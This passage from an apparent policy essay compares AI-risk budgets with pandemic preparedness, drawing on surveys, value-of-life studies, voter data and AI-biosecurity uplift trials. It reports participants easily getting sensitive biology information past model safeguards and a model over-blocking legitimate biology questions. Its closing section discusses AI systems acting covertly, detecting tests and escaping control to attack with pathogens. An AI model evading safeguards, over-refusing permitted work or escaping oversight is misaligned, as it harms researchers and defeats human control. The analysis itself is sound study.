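The available polls measure agreement with a statement about priorities, not willingness to pay. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the statement in 2023. It says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal ...". In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among 89 people who attended the public event in the paper's title, held at Harvard, 93% agreed beforehand and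 96% afterwards.

Someone can agree with the statement comparing AI with pandemics while thinking that pandemics get far too little funding, or without knowing that they get about 0.012% of GDP, so agreement does not necessarily mean support for equal budgets. Agreement also ranges from 40% to 96%, depending on who answers.

Newer surveys have the same limitation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation. None of these questions includes a price. The nearest thing to a price is in a question about whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty, but that question is not specifically about AI.

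A programme can have public support and still have a very small budget. In the Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities, but the programme has cost each American about a dollar a year.

A survey that did ask for a sum would need careful design. Suppose 130 million American households each offered $20 a month for an AI safety programme, for a total of $31 billion a year. If they would offer the same $20 whether the programme removed half of the risk or a thousandth of it, the total would not help anyone choose between programmes, even though it would look like strong support for a large budget. The pandemic benchmark would also appear to transfer almost perfectly, because people would offer similar amounts for pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

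*Willingness to bear the costs of preventative public health measures* re-estimates the results of a 2003 American survey about policies to prevent illness and early death, then applies them to COVID-19 using county incomes and unemployment rates from 2020. This is benefit transfer between fairly similar policies, but adjusting for incomes would not make answers about ordinary illness apply to losing control of AI.

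### Does it matter how people die?

The missing value for AI might be higher or lower than the value for pandemics, even if the number of deaths were the same. To study such differences, the economist Kip Viscusi and others developed a method in which people choose between two policies that cost the same but prevent different kinds of death. In an example from Shogren's lecture slides, one policy prevents 50 deaths from an environmental disaster and the other prevents 100 deaths from a pandemic. Someone who prefers the first policy considers an environmental death at least twice as important as a pandemic death.

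For *Catastrophic Risk*, Pike, Shogren and colleagues (2020) asked 321 Americans in July 2013 to choose between saving people from different threats. The average respondent valued saving one person from terrorism as much as saving nearly 1.5 people from a pandemic, and saving one person from an environmental disaster as much as saving two from a pandemic. Combining these rates with earlier results, Pike and colleagues estimated that saving a life from a pandemic is worth about $4.0 million, compared with $9.4 million for saving one from a traffic accident.

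In early 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had dominated the news, the researchers surveyed another 357 people, expecting pandemic deaths to count for more. The value rose by only 10%, to $4.4 million.

Other comparisons give mixed evidence about what makes a death count for more. When a representative sample of Americans chose between preventing deaths from terrorism, natural disasters and traffic accidents, they gave a terrorism death almost twice the weight of a natural disaster death, but about the same weight as a traffic death, even though few people dread car crashes. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) suggested that terrorism's advantage could be larger, because dread, ambiguity and lack of control might double the value of a statistical life from its usual level, which they put at about $6.5 million.

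An AI catastrophe would be frightening, ambiguous and beyond most people's control, which suggests that people would pay extra to prevent deaths from one. But it is also abstract and unprecedented, and Pike and colleagues find that people favour preventing disasters they can easily picture. People might therefore value preventing a death from AI even less than they valued preventing a pandemic death in 2013.

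Whether a government should apply such a discount depends on its cause. Pike and colleagues think respondents did not fully believe the pandemic policy would save as many people as the question stated, because they found pandemics unlikely. They don't think respondents cared less about people who die in pandemics. If they are right, using $4.0 million in the spending formula would count the same doubt twice, because the formula already multiplies by the probability of the event. The value per life should then be the same for pandemics, AI and traffic.

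Newswise summarises a survey in which people gave more weight to preventing deaths from mass shootings than from international terrorism, even among those who thought terrorism was the greater risk. Some of the difference in the weight people give to preventing different kinds of death may therefore be a real preference rather than a result of their beliefs about risk.

Suppose a death from an AI catastrophe could be valued at anything from 43% of the official value, as pandemic deaths were in 2013, to twice the official value, or $4.3 million to $20 million per life. To be worth spending, a $10 billion budget would have to remove between 0.15% and 0.7% of a 1% risk each year. This fivefold range is small compared with the disagreement about the odds of catastrophe or the effectiveness of the spending.

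### Is extinction worse than the sum of its deaths?

The studies of terrorism and pandemics concern dozens or hundreds of deaths. Extinction might be different in kind, because it also prevents all later lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills almost everyone, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second and third outcomes differ far more than the first and second.

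*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports several experiments in which about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States compared human extinction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. Most people thought extinction was the worst outcome and that humanity should prevent it. But fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% dead to 100% was a bigger loss than going from nobody dead to 80%.

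The share of people who saw extinction as uniquely bad depended a good deal on the question. It was higher when the victims were an animal species, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. About half saw extinction this way when told to consider the long-term consequences, and most did when the question described a wonderful future that extinction would prevent. Schubert, Caviola and Faber conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

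Someone who only counted deaths would say that losing the first 80% of people is four times as bad as losing the last 20%. The majority's answer therefore matches what the standard formula assumes, though people who gave extinction moderate extra weight could also answer this way. It is not evidence that the public counts extinction as less than the sum of individual deaths, which is one of Chevalier's explanations for low asteroid spending.

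The minority's answer implies a larger premium. If the deaths of the first 80% of people count as 80, and the deaths of the last 20% are at least as bad, then extinction counts as at least 160. It would count as 100 if every death counted equally. For the people who gave this answer, the value per life in an extinction would be at least 1.6 times the ordinary value, or $16 million at the official rate. The premium has no upper limit, because some of them may think the loss of the future outweighs everything else.

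Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists try to increase public concern for future generations. But they would have governments pay for measures that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, only when people alive today are willing to fund them. That seems a fair rule, but it needs a measure of willingness to pay that does not double when someone rewords the question. The experiments also asked people which loss was worse, not what they would pay to avoid it. People's offers change so little with the number of lives at stake that someone who thinks extinction is far worse than anything else might still offer €20 a month.

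### Voters reward relief

Elections provide evidence that doesn't depend on hypothetical questions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote share of the president's party with federal spending in the three years before the election, treating disaster relief and preparedness separately. Relief mostly means payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who have lost crops. Preparedness includes flood defences, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes.

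Because counties differ in many ways that affect both spending and votes, the analysis used changes within each county, removed national swings, and adjusted for disaster damage and the previous result for the president's party. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for that party, or about $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

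Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. The extra spending came to $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, they also estimated the total damage prevented, which was about $15 per dollar with 4% interest and 6% yearly wear.

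These are average returns, and the next project may be less valuable than the last. The estimate also covers only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

The best clue to why voters don't reward such a good investment is that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did no better than preparedness. Almost all preparedness is for shared purposes (only 0.4% of it went to individuals), so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally. A tendency to notice only spending just before an election doesn't explain the lack of reward, because spending in the final year had about the same effect as spending over three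 years. Voters also didn't reward projects that began and finished within one presidential term.

Pandemic preparedness and AI safety also serve mostly shared purposes. But extending the study's results to pandemics is a guess, because its preparedness programmes dealt mainly with floods, fires and earthquakes, and the one health emergency fund in the data counted as relief.

The study also found no clear sign that voters punish spending on preparedness, so a president could apparently spend more on it without losing votes. The obstacle is a lack of reward rather than opposition. This may be a bigger problem for AI, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no voters to learn from it. A flood at least reminds voters that defences matter, even though a politician who neglected those defences can still win votes with generous relief afterwards.

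### Two readings of a small budget

If voters overlook preparedness because it is hard to see, budgets understate what informed citizens would pay. The damage figures support this reading. As with the vaccine factories, a low value on lives can't explain the failure to spend, because flood damage is already measured in dollars. If the next dollar spent on preparedness does nearly as well as the average one, it avoids nearly $15 of damage, and a government that doesn't spend it is not following its citizens' valuations. If pandemic budgets understated those valuations to the same degree, a value per life inferred from them could be up to fifteen times too low.

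Budgets may instead be small because people don't care very much about preparedness. Voters could have rewarded it in five elections and didn't. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 30% of residents named levees and flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named them as their main concern. Even in March 2020, 45% of the Europeans whom Himmler and colleagues surveyed agreed that outbreaks start in other countries and that those countries should deal with them. The low weight Americans gave to pandemic deaths in 2013 and 2015 also fits the low budgets of those years.

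Voters also have some self-interest in ignoring preparedness. Before the 2004 election, federal relief came to 59 cents for every dollar of disaster damage. Voters who expect the rest of the country to compensate them have less reason to demand flood defences, although the country as a whole still loses.

Some newer evidence favours the first reading. In a national survey experiment, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. If politicians misjudge voters in this way, budgets could stay low even when the public would support higher ones.

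People can express interest in a survey without giving anything up, so this doesn't refute the voting data. They may sincerely want preparedness and still forget about it when they vote. But in 2006, when flood control was itself on the ballot and Katrina was a recent memory, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for it. In Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not directly protect, 67% voted in favour. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, provides weaker evidence. It gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Relative to the previous election, the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this.

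Preparedness budgets probably understate what people would pay if they understood what the money buys. People in Europe and America say they would pay more for pandemic protection than their governments spend, and voters have supported preparedness when given the chance. But the size of the gap is unknown. People may say they would pay more than they really would, and the amounts they give don't reflect the number of lives at stake, so these amounts can't replace budgets as a benchmark. Correcting for voters' neglect of preparedness would raise the AI budget that pandemic spending appears to justify, perhaps severalfold, but it wouldn't show that the money would reduce the risk.

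## Pandemics caused with the help of AI

Pandemic spending should work best as a benchmark for AI when the AI catastrophe is itself a pandemic. If someone used AI to make or release a pathogen, the victims would die of a disease, and vaccines, masks and early detection would help much as they do in a natural outbreak. The value per life should carry over almost unchanged. It might be a little low, since Americans in a 2013 survey valued saving one person from terrorism as much as saving nearly 1.5 people from a pandemic. The remaining unknowns are how much AI adds to the risk and how much of the risk a government can remove.

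### What experts expected

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities. The table gives the experts' median answers. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

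| Situation | Chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their best models off the open internet and make it hard for users to trick them into giving dangerous help. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about two thirds of the risk, and almost nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. This estimate is more specific than any estimate of what AI safety spending achieves in general, but it is still a guess, since both the rules and the scenario are hypothetical.

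Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was then 1.5% a year. But when the institute later surveyed 77 forecasters about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, their median estimate was still 0.3%. The test result seems to have worried people less than the experts had predicted.

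### What novices managed in a laboratory

Those 77 forecasters also tried to predict the result of an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

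Because so few people finished, a trial like this would have detected a doubling of the odds of success from AI only about 36% of the time. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for the models of mid-2025, but a moderate one is possible.

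Novices gained much more from AI on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI made novices about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so some novices were getting less from the models than they could have.

The forecasters had expected AI to help more in the laboratory. Their median prediction was that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. After they learned this, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely. So they thought a fivefold gain in skill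 would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive and a way to avoid the police.

### Stronger models

The models in the trial are now well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, many failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill may have come from bad advice. The original results implied that 56 people in the AI group had begun the hands-on work with the right materials, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to these failures, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

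Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic was assessing its own products in both cases, and an outside review by MCNAIR urged it to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

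Other evidence suggests that the models still fall short of experts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents could read real records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and choose what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions.

A trial of novices also can't show how much AI helps people who already have training. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biology research by scientists using Claude (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*).

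### From test results to a budget

The spending formula requires an estimate of deaths, and *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests are from providing one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) attempts such an estimate for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In its main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The estimate of 14,000 is very uncertain, with a range of about 1,200 to 305,000.

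The medians of eleven reviewers' own estimates imply an increase of 6,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. All these numbers are fairly close to the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Righetti also worked on the institute's study and on the laboratory trial.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, or roughly $8 million each. The United States spends far less per expected pandemic death, about $320,000. If all the victims were American, spending at that rate would come to $3.8 billion a year, enough to double the four main preparedness budget lines. If Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population, they would account for about 500 of the deaths, and the budget would be $160 million a year.

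Even $3.8 billion is much less than the $108 billion a year that the same rate gives for a 1% chance of extinction within a decade, because the smaller figure is based on far fewer expected deaths.

Lowering the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% means the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since every epidemic in the forecast kills at least 100,000 people. In proportion to population, about 35 of those deaths would be American, so the safeguards would be worth at least $350 million a year to the United States at the official value. If the typical epidemic killed 2.5 million people, which is Righetti's central figure, they would be worth about $8.8 billion a year. These estimates apply only once AI can enable half of non-experts to make influenza, and the trial suggests that the models of 2025 were far from that.

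### Pandemic money or AI money?

Britain is already spending public money on the overlap between pandemic and AI risk. In October 2026 it announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens. HM Treasury lists the initiative under "AI Security", alongside new funding for the AI Security Institute.

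The lab's work sounds more like pandemic preparedness. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It covers "a wide range of biological risks", only some of which are enabled by AI. A programme that uses AI does not necessarily protect people against AI. For example, using AI to detect natural influenza would still be pandemic preparedness.

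OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more in computing, model credits, access and technical support. With the government's £100 million, this makes up the advertised £300 million, but the companies' share is not evidence of what British taxpayers will pay. It probably also costs the companies less than its stated value.

The choice of column greatly affects any comparison. Leaving out biosecurity reduces the AI security money in Britain's package from £415 million to £250 million, or from about £6 per head to £3.60. The table adds an invented £1 billion for the rest of Britain's pandemic preparedness.

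| Where the £165 million goes | Pandemic total | AI total | Pandemic spending per £1 on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI column | £1,000 million | £415 million | £2.41 |
| Pandemic column | £1,165 million | £250 million | £4.66 |
| Both columns | £1,165 million | £415 million | £2.81 |

In the last row, the government appears to spend £1,580 million when it spends £1,415 million. Double counting also makes the two budgets look more alike than they would if the shared money were counted only as pandemic spending, so someone could conclude that Britain had nearly closed the gap when it had only relabelled part of its pandemic budget.

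Counting the same deaths twice can lead a government to overspend. Suppose the American government lists Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths under both pandemics and AI, assumes all of them are American, and budgets $320,000 per death in each category. It would then set aside $3.8 billion twice for the same danger. It might also credit two detection networks with saving the same people and buy both, when only one is worth the cost.

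A cost-benefit test counts each death a programme prevents once, whatever the cause, so it doesn't need the columns. Pandemics like COVID-19 kill about 12,000 Americans a year on average. If a detection network prevented 3% of expected deaths, it would prevent 360 of these, plus 15 of the 500 American deaths that AI would add. At the official value, the network would be worth $3.75 billion a year, including $150 million for preventing the deaths added by AI. If a government still wants two columns, it can divide the cost in the same proportion, which puts 96% under pandemics. If all of Righetti's 12,000 deaths were American, the cost would be split evenly.

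Inferring willingness to pay from the budget requires knowing what Britain would have spent if AI had posed no danger. The £165 million is evidence of what ministers would pay for protection from AI only if fear of AI persuaded them to fund surveillance they wouldn't have funded otherwise. In that case it would be evidence even though the money also protects people from ordinary influenza. The announcements don't show whether fear of AI affected the decision.

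### What each measure protects against

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Attack without AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection, vaccines, treatments, masks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biology filters on AI models, vetting of users | No | No | Yes |

Pandemics alone can justify the measures in the top row, so a government can fund them without taking any view on AI. Recommendations published by Harvard's Belfer Center would make checks on DNA orders universal. These checks do nothing about natural outbreaks, but the case for them doesn't depend on AI being dangerous either. Only the measures in the bottom row have to be justified entirely by the risk that AI adds.

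Those measures cost the Treasury very little. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology questions, and the burden fell on biologists who had good reasons to ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a compromise in which the public version has strong biology safeguards and biomedical researchers can apply to use the other version.

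Filters on AI models can also fail. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite the safeguards. Gounder points out that Anthropic blocked the five worrying cases without any law requiring it to. A public budget could pay for inspectors to test the filters, which would clearly count as spending on AI risk.

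### Losing control of AI is a different problem

Even if these measures worked perfectly and nobody ever used AI to start an epidemic, the risk that people lose control of AI systems could be as high as before. A biology filter stops people from getting dangerous help from a model, but it does much less if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, perhaps during routine work inside the company that built it.

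Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, as a separate threat with its own evidence. Much of the argument is about whether models can act covertly and whether they can tell when they are being tested. These questions did not arise in the laboratory trial, because staff could check whether a participant had succeeded by examining the samples.

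The two assessments can also change independently. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. It then released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as the previous model.

Pandemic defences would help if an AI system outside human control attacked with a pathogen. If half of the loss-of-control risk came from such attacks and the defences stopped half of them, the defences would remove a quarter of the risk, provided that the AI did not switch to another method. A lone attacker with one plan might give up when it failed, but a very capable AI system could have many other plans, so the true reduction might be close to zero.
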